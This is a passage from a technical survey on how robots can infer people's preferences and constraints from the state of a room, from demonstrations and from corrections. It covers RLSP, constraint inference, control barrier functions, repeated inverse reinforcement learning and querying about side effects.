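In the battery tests, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two spare batteries. When the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. In the easy version, the task reward covers both the door and the running train. In the hard version, it covers only the door, and the robot has to work out that it should use the last battery. The penalties treat using the battery as damage. RLSP succeeds, but it can't distinguish between Alice wanting the train to run and wanting to get rid of batteries, so it gives some weight to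 both. The mistake does no harm here, but in a house without a train, the same reward would favour throwing batteries away.

The last vase is far from Alice's usual route but on the robot's. RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks it. Suppose Alice's direct route takes 4 steps and a route through the vase takes 14. Even if she didn't care about the vase, it would survive with probability 0.99995, so its survival is almost no evidence that she cares.

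Neither a better algorithm nor a full recording of Alice's day could supply the missing evidence, because she never had a reason to go near the vase. All IRL learns from choices, and a robot with a different job will face choices that the person never had to make.

RLSP could still handle the missing evidence better. It returns a single estimate, so unlike Bayesian IRL, it doesn't distinguish between evidence that Alice is indifferent to something and a lack of evidence about her preferences. Shah and colleagues wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior, but found it slower and noisier in early trials and didn't pursue it. They suggested that it could support risk-averse planning or asking Alice questions, either of which might save the far-away vase.

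RLSP passes five of the six tests, but its inventors designed most of them to show its properties, so where the methods fail matters more than the score. The penalties fail when people want something changed, while RLSP fails to infer what people want if they never had a choice.

### Guessing at the past

A robot in a real home won't know what the rooms looked like before Alice moved in. When Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that treated every earlier state as equally likely, it behaved as well or better. The weights on vases and apples became weaker, because the vase might never have been in Alice's way and the apples might already have been in the basket. The spurious liking for carpets disappeared.

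The robot now also avoided the far-away vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. This is a good outcome, but it depends on choices Alice didn't face. The robot would have been just as careful if the vase had been something she didn't mind losing, so in this room its ignorance of where she started acts rather like a mild impact penalty.

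The assumed length of the past matters more. The robot learns little if it assumes too short a past, while too long a past still teaches it what to avoid but makes it worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. Too long a past also makes the robot overconfident about what to avoid. If it assumes ten crossings when there was only one, it will turn odds of 8 to 1 into about a billion to 1. That does no harm to a vase, but the robot would be equally certain that it should avoid breaking a cardboard box that Alice had been meaning to throw out.

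RLSP also needs a model of how the world works. If the model didn't include dust settling by itself, RLSP would infer that Alice had made the vase dusty on purpose. It also treats the observed state as the end of her plan, so a robot that arrived while she was still redecorating might conclude that she likes dust sheets on the sofa.

Finally, people value some things they did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need. RLSP would infer no preference for it, because no human effort put it there.

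### Simulating backwards

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum over all pasts with samples, so that the method could work in larger worlds. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to guess which action came just before a given state and which state came before that action. It then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and add up the features along the way.
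2. From the earlier state this reaches, simulate forwards with the policy that fits the current reward, and add up the features again.
3. Raise the weights of features that were more common in the backward runs, and lower the others.

For example, if the current reward favours breaking vases, the forward runs will contain broken vases, but the backward runs from an intact vase will not, so the weight on broken vases falls.

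The algorithm learns its own features by compressing and reconstructing states, but it still needs a simulator of the world. The reward remains a weighted sum of those features because a single state contains too little information to train a more flexible reward function, which could score the observed state 1 and every other state 0.

The most striking result was with a simulated two-legged "cheetah". From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to make it balance in much the same way, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The snapshot included the speed of each joint, so it contained more information than a photograph. Other results were weaker. For running backwards, the policy learned from one snapshot scored 5,730, compared with 13,361 for the policy that produced the snapshot and 12,443 for a simpler method that rewarded the cheetah for staying close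 to the snapshot's features. Errors in the backward simulation also accumulated, so the algorithm simulated no more than ten steps back.

These experiments were about learning skills, not avoiding damage. To test side effects, Lindner and colleagues went back to the small grids and hand-written features, where Deep RLSP behaved like the exact method. When Deep RLSP learned nothing about the far-away vase, they counted that as correct because there was nothing to learn. Nobody has yet shown that either algorithm can protect a vase in a realistic room.

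Later work has reduced the computation needed for this backward reasoning, but mostly for inferring goals. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts computer graphics methods for tracing light back from a camera. Its method needed 10 samples per possible goal on a 7-by-7 grid, where an earlier method had used over 300,000, and it didn't require fixing the length of the past. The model's guesses matched those of people looking at the same snapshots, which suggests that the inference is at least natural.

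Household robotics researchers have used the idea without the simulation. *ConSOR* (2023) infers how somebody organises a pantry from the items already on its shelves. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 people and used a language model to place new objects. Methods that combined the current shelves with earlier arrangements by the same person did better than methods that used only one of the two. A language model can probably predict fairly well what people do with vases, which might supply some of the information missing from a single snapshot. But these experiments tested where things belong, not what a robot might damage on the way.

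### Using both

Relative reachability and RLSP both need a model of the world. Relative reachability also needs a definition of doing nothing, which can be hard to supply. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. RLSP instead needs a list of features, a model of how Alice chooses and a guess at how long she has been there.

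Both are hard to scale up. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments because they require the agent to observe the state. Work on penalties continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Its method allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of those goals and adjusts the penalty's strength during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

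The two approaches fail in different situations, which is a good reason to combine them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a penalty could serve as a prior for a learned reward. The robot would start with a mild aversion to every irreversible change, and would keep it in the room with the far-away vase, where it would find no evidence either way. In the room with the batteries, the missing battery and the running train would be evidence that Alice accepts the loss of the battery. The same prior would also protect things like the oxygen in the air.

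Combining RLSP with a relative reachability penalty makes most sense where people have lived for a while and the robot's work resembles theirs. A new building has no history to learn from, so the robot would have to rely almost entirely on the penalty. The combination also fails when someone wants a change they have never made before. If Alice asks for more light in the kitchen, RLSP would infer that she values the wall she has left standing for ten years, and relative reachability would treat it as irreplaceable, so the robot would have to ask her whether it can remove the wall. Shah similarly proposed treating what the robot learns from the state as an initial belief, to be updated through further interaction with the person.

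## People walking round an obstacle: inferring constraints

Someone who always walks round a vase may merely dislike breaking it, or may rule it out entirely. The IRL methods described so far can express only a dislike, because they give every harm a weight, and an agent will accept a weighted harm in exchange for enough of something else. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead infers *constraints*, which are states, actions or features that are forbidden whatever the reward.

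Scobee and Sastry's main example used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a floor to a fixed goal. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and ran maximum entropy IRL on walks across the empty floor, which gave a reward function favouring short routes. They then looked for the forbidden squares that would best explain how the walks changed when an obstacle was in the way. The method found the obstacle but missed some of the obstacle's squares, although forbidding the ones it found already made walks through the rest unlikely. It also marked three free squares as forbidden.

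### A harm with no price

Suppose breaking a vase has a weight of −5, each step has a weight of −1, and the short way, through the vase, takes 4 steps. The robot goes round if the detour adds fewer than 5 steps. It therefore takes a 6-step detour, but if somebody moves a bookcase and the detour grows to 10 steps, it breaks the vase. A robot with a constraint against breaking the vase takes the detour however long it is, and stays where it is if there is no way round.

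A constraint also describes careful people better. If someone always takes the detour, a constraint fits their behaviour exactly, whereas maximum entropy IRL never converges on a weight.

A hard constraint is the wrong tool for harms that people accept for a good enough reason. A robot that had learned never to break a vase would not knock one over to reach a child in a burning room, though most people would. A *soft constraint* allows a limited total amount of harm. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) covers only hard constraints, which allow none, and argues that safety rules are often of this kind.

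They also point out that people tend to express goals as "do this task while not doing these other things", where the task is easy to write down but the other things are not. This is nearly the same as the side-effect problem. The designer supplies the reward for moving a box, and the agent learns what to avoid from people who move boxes without breaking anything.

### The tempting path that nobody took

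*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes an earlier method, which looks for trajectories that would have scored better than the demonstrated ones. If a better path was available and the demonstrator didn't take it, something on it was probably forbidden. Usually many different constraints could explain why the demonstrator avoided that path, and Scobee and Sastry wanted a principled way to rank them.

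They assume that the task reward $R$ is known. Under the maximum entropy model, a trajectory that obeys the constraint set $C$ has a probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, and one that breaks it has a probability of zero. For $N$ demonstrations that all obey $C$,

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\frac{\prod_i e^{R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)^N}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all the permitted trajectories. Only $Z(C)$ depends on the choice of constraints, so the best set makes it as small as possible without excluding a demonstration. Let $P_0$ be the model with no constraints. The problem is then

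$$C^*=\arg\max_C\;P_0(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ rules out})$$

subject to $C$ ruling out none of the demonstrations.

In the room with the vase, the unconstrained model gives the short path, which breaks the vase, a probability of 0.88 and the detour a probability of 0.12. A constraint against breaking vases rules out the short path, so the probability of each observed detour rises from 0.12 to 1, about eight times as high. Forbidding the detour instead would contradict what the person did.

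Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, which is to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time:

1. List the candidates, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. Remove any that a demonstration violates.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the probability that a trajectory under the current model would violate it.
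3. Provisionally add the candidate with the highest probability, and recompute the model.
4. Measure how much closer the model has come to the demonstrations. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, drop the last constraint and stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The measure in step 4 is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the demonstrations perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse. Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but the greedy version always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size.

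Suppose the room also has a 10-step route behind the sofa, which nobody takes. Once the vase is off limits, the sofa route has a probability of 0.018 under the model. Forbidding it would reduce the divergence by 0.018, less than Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm correctly stops without forbidding it.

If the sofa route took 7 steps, the model would give it a probability of 0.27, and forbidding it would reduce the divergence by 0.31. An agent that had seen one person take the detour would therefore forbid the sofa too. After seeing ten people, it would make this mistake only if all ten happened to avoid the sofa, which has a probability of about 4%.

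Scobee and Sastry observed the same pattern on a 9-by-9 grid with simulated demonstrators. More demonstrations led to fewer false constraints, while a very low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations produced many false ones. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and few demonstrators would have moved that way anyway, just as Alice had no reason to go near the far-away vase.

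The method also needs a good model of the task. The experiment with the volunteers included walks across the same floor without the obstacle, but a household robot would rarely have such data. If the walkers had avoided a doorway because it was draughty, and the reward counted only distance, the algorithm could have inferred that the doorway was forbidden. David Lindner and others proposed an alternative that needs no reward, because it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and has the agent mix demonstrated trajectories. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object that such an agent may do very badly at any new task.

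### Slips and careless people

If actions have uncertain results, people can end up in a forbidden state by accident. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use maximum causal entropy and set a maximum acceptable probability that an action leads to each constrained state. They normally set this limit to the highest risk any demonstrator took. If the riskiest thing anyone did was walk along a ledge with a 10% chance of slipping into the vase, the limit is 10%. On a slippery grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the first five constraints inferred were right. The sixth was wrong and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered, and the method missed real constraints beyond that area.

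Carelessness is harder to deal with. If 99 people walk round the vase and one knocks it over, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm removes "never break the vase" from its list because one demonstration violates it. The other 99 demonstrations then make no difference. Maximum entropy IRL would give a broken vase a weight of about −6.6 from the same data, which is still a strong deterrent. A constraint gives firmer protection than a weight only when no demonstration violates it.

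Anwar and colleagues' method is less brittle. A neural network gives each state and action a score $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The gradient for its parameters $\theta$ compares the demonstrations with the agent's own behaviour:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

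Here $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores along a trajectory. Training raises the scores of what people do and lowers the scores of what the agent does. It alternates with reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its reward while staying almost entirely within the current constraints. An extra term favours permitting behaviour, so that the network learns few constraints.

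In one test, the agent was supposed to drive laps of a track and earned 3 points for each coin tile it entered. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on one tile, but it drove laps when given constraints learned from an expert that did so. The method also taught two simulated robots with many joints to stay out of a region behind them, where they could have earned more reward.

### How often the learned rules fail

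*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four neural methods on five robot tasks and two highway tasks. The robots had to stay on one side of a line. In one highway task the car had to stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other it had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The surrounding traffic came from recordings of real roads, but the demonstrators were agents trained to follow these rules, because nobody knows exactly which rules human drivers follow.

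| Task | Penalty added to the reward | Plain classifier | Maximum entropy | Posterior over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The figures are the share of 100 test runs in which the agent broke the rule. No method was best everywhere, and on the pendulum and the swimmer even the best one broke the rule in about 40% of runs. The method in the first column, which turns the learned constraint into a penalty in the reward, had the fewest violations on the highway, but its agent drove very badly, with an average reward under the distance rule of −17.0, compared with 4.6 for the method in the last column, which Liu and colleagues introduced.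 That method learns a distribution over how permissible each action is, so its agent tends to be cautious where there is little evidence.

These results came from demonstrations without violations. Liu and colleagues then added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule, and the agents broke it more often as that share rose. Anwar and colleagues' maximum entropy method was the most robust, but it still got much worse at 80%. A graded score therefore tolerates some careless demonstrations, but these results don't justify using a learned constraint as the only protection against a serious accident.

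### Rules that hold for every task

A learned constraint can also forbid too much. Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned from a four-legged robot to two others, a simple point-shaped robot and a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots do their tasks well. With constraints from the two baseline methods, the robots committed no violations but received less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, which suggests that the baseline constraints also forbade a lot of harmless behaviour.

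Kim and colleagues attribute this fault to learning from a single task. If people only ever cross the room by the detour, a rule against leaving the detour explains their behaviour just as well as a rule against breaking the vase. But if someone goes behind the sofa to fetch a book, that shows people are allowed to go there. A kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, so demonstrations of both tasks are evidence about the same rule.

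They set this up as a game over $K$ tasks with known rewards $r^1,\dots,r^K$. The constraint $c$ gives positive scores to what it forbids. For a reward or constraint $f$, let $G_i(f)$ be the expected total of $f$ under the agent's policy $\pi^i$ for task $i$, minus the expert's total:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda^i\,G_i(c)-G_i(r^i)\Big]$$

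One player chooses the constraint and another chooses a policy for each task. The multiplier $\lambda^i$ is the penalty weight for breaking the constraint in task $i$, and the algorithm raises it as long as the policy keeps breaking the constraint. The constraint player does best by forbidding things that the policies do for reward but the experts don't do in any task. For example, forbidding the space behind the sofa is a poor choice if an expert has walked there in one of the tasks.

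Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the robot could walk through walls but was penalised for doing so. From one task, their algorithm inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and combining the results also failed. Learning a single constraint from all ten tasks together recovered approximately the right walls.

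Recovering the true constraint exactly would require far more variety. In the worst case, it takes one suitably different expert for every pair of state and action, or 648 experts for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as a "red herring" for realistic problems. They prove that a moderate number of experts is enough to keep the average violation low if future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. However, the average can be low even if the robot violates the constraint on an unusual task that gives it a reason to go somewhere no expert was tempted to go.

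### Rules that depend on the robot's brakes

A robot moving fast enough to need half a metre to stop will hit the vase if it is heading towards it from any closer. It must therefore avoid such states as well as the collision itself. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) cite a proof that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the full set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

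They use the inferred set to train a *control barrier function*, a function $B(x)$ that is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. A filter then changes the robot's planned control $u$ as little as possible while ensuring that

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from danger, the robot can approach the boundary quickly. Near the boundary it must slow down, and at the boundary it can't go any further. In four simulated settings, including a car and a quadrotor, these filters did better than two earlier ways of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, and about as well as filters trained with correct safety labels.

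The inferred set is too large if the expert also departs from the planned control for reasons unrelated to safety, because the method treats the avoided states as unsafe. It can also be too small for another robot. If a heavier robot needs a metre to stop, a rule learned from the first robot would intervene too late. Anwar and colleagues avoided this problem in their transfer to the point-shaped robot because they restricted that constraint to positions, which mean the same thing for both robots.

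### Learning without breaking anything

Anwar and colleagues' agent has to try forbidden actions while it learns, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real room where it could break vases. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) have the agent try such actions only in its own model of the world. The agent learns from safe demonstrations how actions change its state, then makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the original, the agent treats it as an example of breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues prove that this labelling is correct when the model and the demonstrator are both perfect, because a perfect demonstrator would have taken any better path that was allowed.

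On four mazes, the new method scored 0.71 on average for overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method, which also had data that could contain violations, scored 0.43. On five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier one. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps. However, the new method assumes a perfect demonstrator, which is a much stronger assumption than Boltzmann rationality. If someone wanders over to the window on the way across the room, the agent will find a quicker path and may conclude that it is forbidden.

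An agent can also learn a safe policy directly, without inferring the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains a classifier to detect states that resemble those in the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent receives the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty, and the method caps its estimates of future reward at the level of a demonstrated state. The agent can still learn to return from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one. People gave 40 demonstrations of each task by keyboard. The table shows the average reward and, after the slash, the average safety cost.

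| Task | Person | No safety learning | Posterior over constraints | Safe Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

Safe Q-learning had a lower safety cost than ignoring safety on every task, but it was far from matching the people, who never broke a rule. On the last two tasks, it mostly avoided harm without completing them. It is also unclear which part of the method helps. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the limit on estimated reward in the first task, the average safety cost fell from 34 to 29, although it varied more between runs.

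All these methods use whatever demonstrations people happened to give. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the robot instead chooses where the next demonstration should start and end. It keeps a range of plausible boundaries for the forbidden region and finds the point on one of them where it is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them will probably touch the boundary at that point. In simulations and on a real robot arm, this located the boundary more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random, and nobody had to demonstrate a violation.

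The robot could get the missing evidence about the far-away vase by asking Alice to walk between two points on either side of it. Her path would show whether she avoids it. However, the robot would learn about only one part of the room from each request, and Alice would have to be willing to take walks that are of no use to her.

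## Correcting an agent over many tasks: surprises, corrections and questions

Alice can teach a robot about a vase without taking pointless walks if the robot does its work and she steps in only when it does something she wouldn't have done. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) analysed this arrangement in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot proposes a policy for each of a series of tasks. If a proposal is clearly worse than what Alice would have done, it surprises her, and she demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to keep the total number of surprises small.

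### Standing concerns and passing tasks

Amin and colleagues split Alice's reward into two parts:

$$Y=\theta_*+R$$

The standing part, $\theta_*$, covers what she cares about in everything she does, such as her health, her money and the law. It gives each state a value between −1 and 1, but the agent doesn't know these values. The agent does know the task part, $R$, which changes from one task to the next. If the task is parallel parking, $R$ rewards a car for getting into the space, while $\theta_*$ penalises boxing in the neighbouring cars.

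Watching Alice do a single task can't reveal $\theta_*$. As Ng and Russell's inequality implies, a policy that is optimal for $\theta_*+R$ is also optimal for any positive multiple, $\alpha(\theta_*+R)$. A person with the standing reward

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_*+(\alpha-1)R$$

would therefore have done exactly the same, because $\theta_\alpha+R=\alpha(\theta_*+R)$. Unless the total reward is equal in every state, each $\alpha$ gives a different candidate.

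The difference matters once the task changes, because two weights that both explain a short detour round the vase can lead to different choices about a longer one.

Some differences never matter in any task. Amin and colleagues proved that two standing rewards $\theta$ and $\theta'$ always lead to the same optimal policies if they differ by the same constant in every state, and only then:

1. The value of a policy depends on the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state. These shares add up to 1, so adding a constant $c$ to every state adds $c$ to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.
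2. If the difference is not constant, choose the task reward $R=-\theta'$. Under $\theta'$ the total is then zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Under $\theta$ the total is higher in some state $j$ than in some state $i$. In an environment where the agent can either stay in $i$ or move to $j$ for good, staying is optimal under $\theta'$ but not under $\theta$.

The first step relies on tasks that never end. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) uses the grid puzzle with the box to show what can happen when tasks do end. Suppose reaching the goal adds 1 to the score and jamming the box subtracts 1. The quick route, which jams the box, scores 0, and the safe route scores 1. If the designer also subtracts 1 for every step, the quick route takes 5 steps and scores −5, while the safe route takes 7 and scores −6, so the agent now jams the box.

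### When the agent sets the tasks

If the agent can design the tasks, it can find $\theta_*$ by binary search. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which Alice, in any state, can either stay there or leave for a reference state, where the reward is 0 and nothing more happens. She stays if $\theta_*+R$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. The agent sets $R$, so each choice she makes shows whether $\theta_*$ is above or below $-R$, and the agent can pick the next $R$ to halve the range of possible values.

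Suppose the hidden value of one state is −0.6. The agent always sets the bonus to test the middle of the remaining range:

| Demonstration | Bonus $R$ | Total for staying | What Alice does | Remaining range for the hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.025 | Stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |
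| 5 | 0.5625 | −0.0375 | Leaves | −0.625 to −0.5625 |

Five demonstrations narrow the range from 2 to 0.0625. Each demonstration shows what Alice would do in every state, so the agent can search all the states at once. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

This solves the problem of the far-away vase in principle, because the agent can create the choice that Alice never faced. But it assumes that she chooses perfectly. If she followed the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$, her probability of leaving in the first demonstration would be only 0.65. A wrong choice there would permanently restrict the search to positive values, while one in the fourth demonstration would throw the estimate off by only about 0.025.

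### When the tasks simply arrive

A household robot can't order its tasks to suit its learning. Amin and colleagues therefore also considered tasks that arrive in any order, even one that an opponent has chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. Let $x$ be the list of time shares or average feature totals for the agent's policy, and $x^*$ the list for Alice's. The agent's loss is $(\theta_*+R)\cdot(x^*-x)$, and a loss above $\varepsilon$ counts as a mistake. The algorithm works as follows:

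1. Enclose all the standing rewards that are still possible in an ellipsoid, with centre $c$.
2. In each task, propose the policy that would be best if $c$ were Alice's standing reward.
3. If the loss is no more than $\varepsilon$, change nothing.
4. After a mistake, Alice reveals $x^*$. Cut the ellipsoid through its centre and keep the half where $(\theta-c)\cdot(x^*-x)\ge0$. Then replace that half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.

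The true reward is always in the half that the agent keeps. Alice's policy beats the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$ under $\theta_*+R$, but does no better than the agent's under $c+R$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels $R$ and leaves $(\theta_*-c)\cdot(x^*-x)>\varepsilon$.

With $d$ unknown weights, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The cuts never remove rewards that are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one on every weight, so the volume can't shrink indefinitely. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one limits the number of mistakes $M$:

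$$M\;\le\;2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

This bound is of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With one unknown weight, the ellipsoid is an interval and the method is again a binary search. With 15 weights, one for each feature of the simulated highway, and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 2,400 mistakes.

Any algorithm makes at least order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case. An opponent can ask about one weight at a time and set $R$ so that the agent's best guess is right only half the time. The agent then makes about $d/2$ mistakes in each pass through the weights, and each pass only halves the remaining uncertainty.

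The bound holds however many tasks the robot does, but it doesn't limit how late the mistakes can happen. If the same task keeps coming up, the robot can copy Alice's first demonstration and never surprise her again, while learning nothing more about $\theta_*$. So years without a surprise are evidence only about the kinds of task the robot has been doing.

In practice, Alice would see a single run rather than a whole policy. In a second version of the algorithm, she steps in when an action is worse than the best one by more than $\varepsilon$. She demonstrates from that point, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach the same situation. Single runs are noisy, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each cut, which raises the bound by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

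### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A bound on the number of mistakes is reassuring if each one does little harm. But any loss above $\varepsilon$ counts as one mistake, whether the robot scuffs a wall or starts a fire, and the bound allows the fire to come first. In the version with proposals, Alice could review each policy before the robot carries it out, so a mistake would only take up her time. In the version with single runs, she steps in only after the robot has broken the vase.

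Alice also has to notice when the agent's policy is poor. Amin and colleagues say that a poor policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is poor. That seems too lenient for side effects, since Alice may not find the damp behind the wall until a year later.

In Frye and Feige's method, the agent asks a person before acting in unfamiliar surroundings. It asks with probability $p^f$, where $f$ is the number of times it has already asked when the neighbouring cells looked the same. It offers two possible actions, and the person can choose one, accept either or reject both. In a small grid, the agent had to reach a goal on land without falling into the water. The table shows averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best policy.

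| How the agent learned | Falls into the water | Questions before acting | Comparisons of past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Some questions first ($p=0.5$) | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Frequent questions first ($p=0.99$) | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth agents asked for about the same number of answers, but asking first prevented nearly all the falls. In this experiment, a program that always answered correctly stood in for the person, and the grid had few distinct surroundings. In a real home, the agent would ask far more often, and Alice might start approving without looking.

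### Pushing the arm or moving the laptop

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) let people correct a robot by pushing it instead of demonstrating the whole task. Their robot treats a push as evidence that its reward is wrong, whereas most robots that work near people give way when pushed and then return to their original path.

Let $\xi_R$ be the path the robot has planned. The robot spreads the effect of the push smoothly along that path, and takes the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person wants. With $\Phi$ for the feature totals of a path, it updates its estimated weights:

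$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Suppose the robot is carrying a mug too high. If the heights along its planned path add up to 20 and those along the corrected path to 14, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers the weight on height by 0.6. The robot then replans the rest of the task. This weight update is the one from maximum margin planning, but the robot applies it while still moving.

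Ten people tried it on an arm with seven joints. The arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop, and they had to correct it. People needed significantly less force and less time to correct the learning arm than one that gave way and then returned to its plan, and the learning arm's movements were closer to the desired ones. They rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding how they wanted the task done, and the other arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable. However, Bajcsy and colleagues had shown them the desired path, and the robot had only two features to consider, its speed and the one that was wrong.

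With more features, a push becomes ambiguous. Pushing the robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, and the robot could take any of these as the reason for the push. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026) suggests moving the laptop instead. Because the robot's motion is kept fixed, its speed, posture and path length don't change, so only the laptop's position can explain the edit.

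The method learns from a series of states that runs from bad to good. In one test, the arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the series came from moving the arm, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When it came from moving the laptop, a model with hand-built descriptions of how the arm relates to each object learned roughly the right rule. Two other, more flexible models also picked out the laptop, but avoided too wide an area around it. The flexible models did better in another test, where the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup.

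The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would think of moving the laptop. Moving an object is also impractical if it is a wall. They collect corrections in extended reality, where a person can show the robot a bad state without breaking anything.

### Asking about carpets and doors

A robot can also ask which side effects are acceptable. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a home into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it hasn't been told about. The robot leaves the unknown ones alone until it has permission to change them. This is safer than relying on a learned weight, but it may leave the robot with a very slow plan or none at all.

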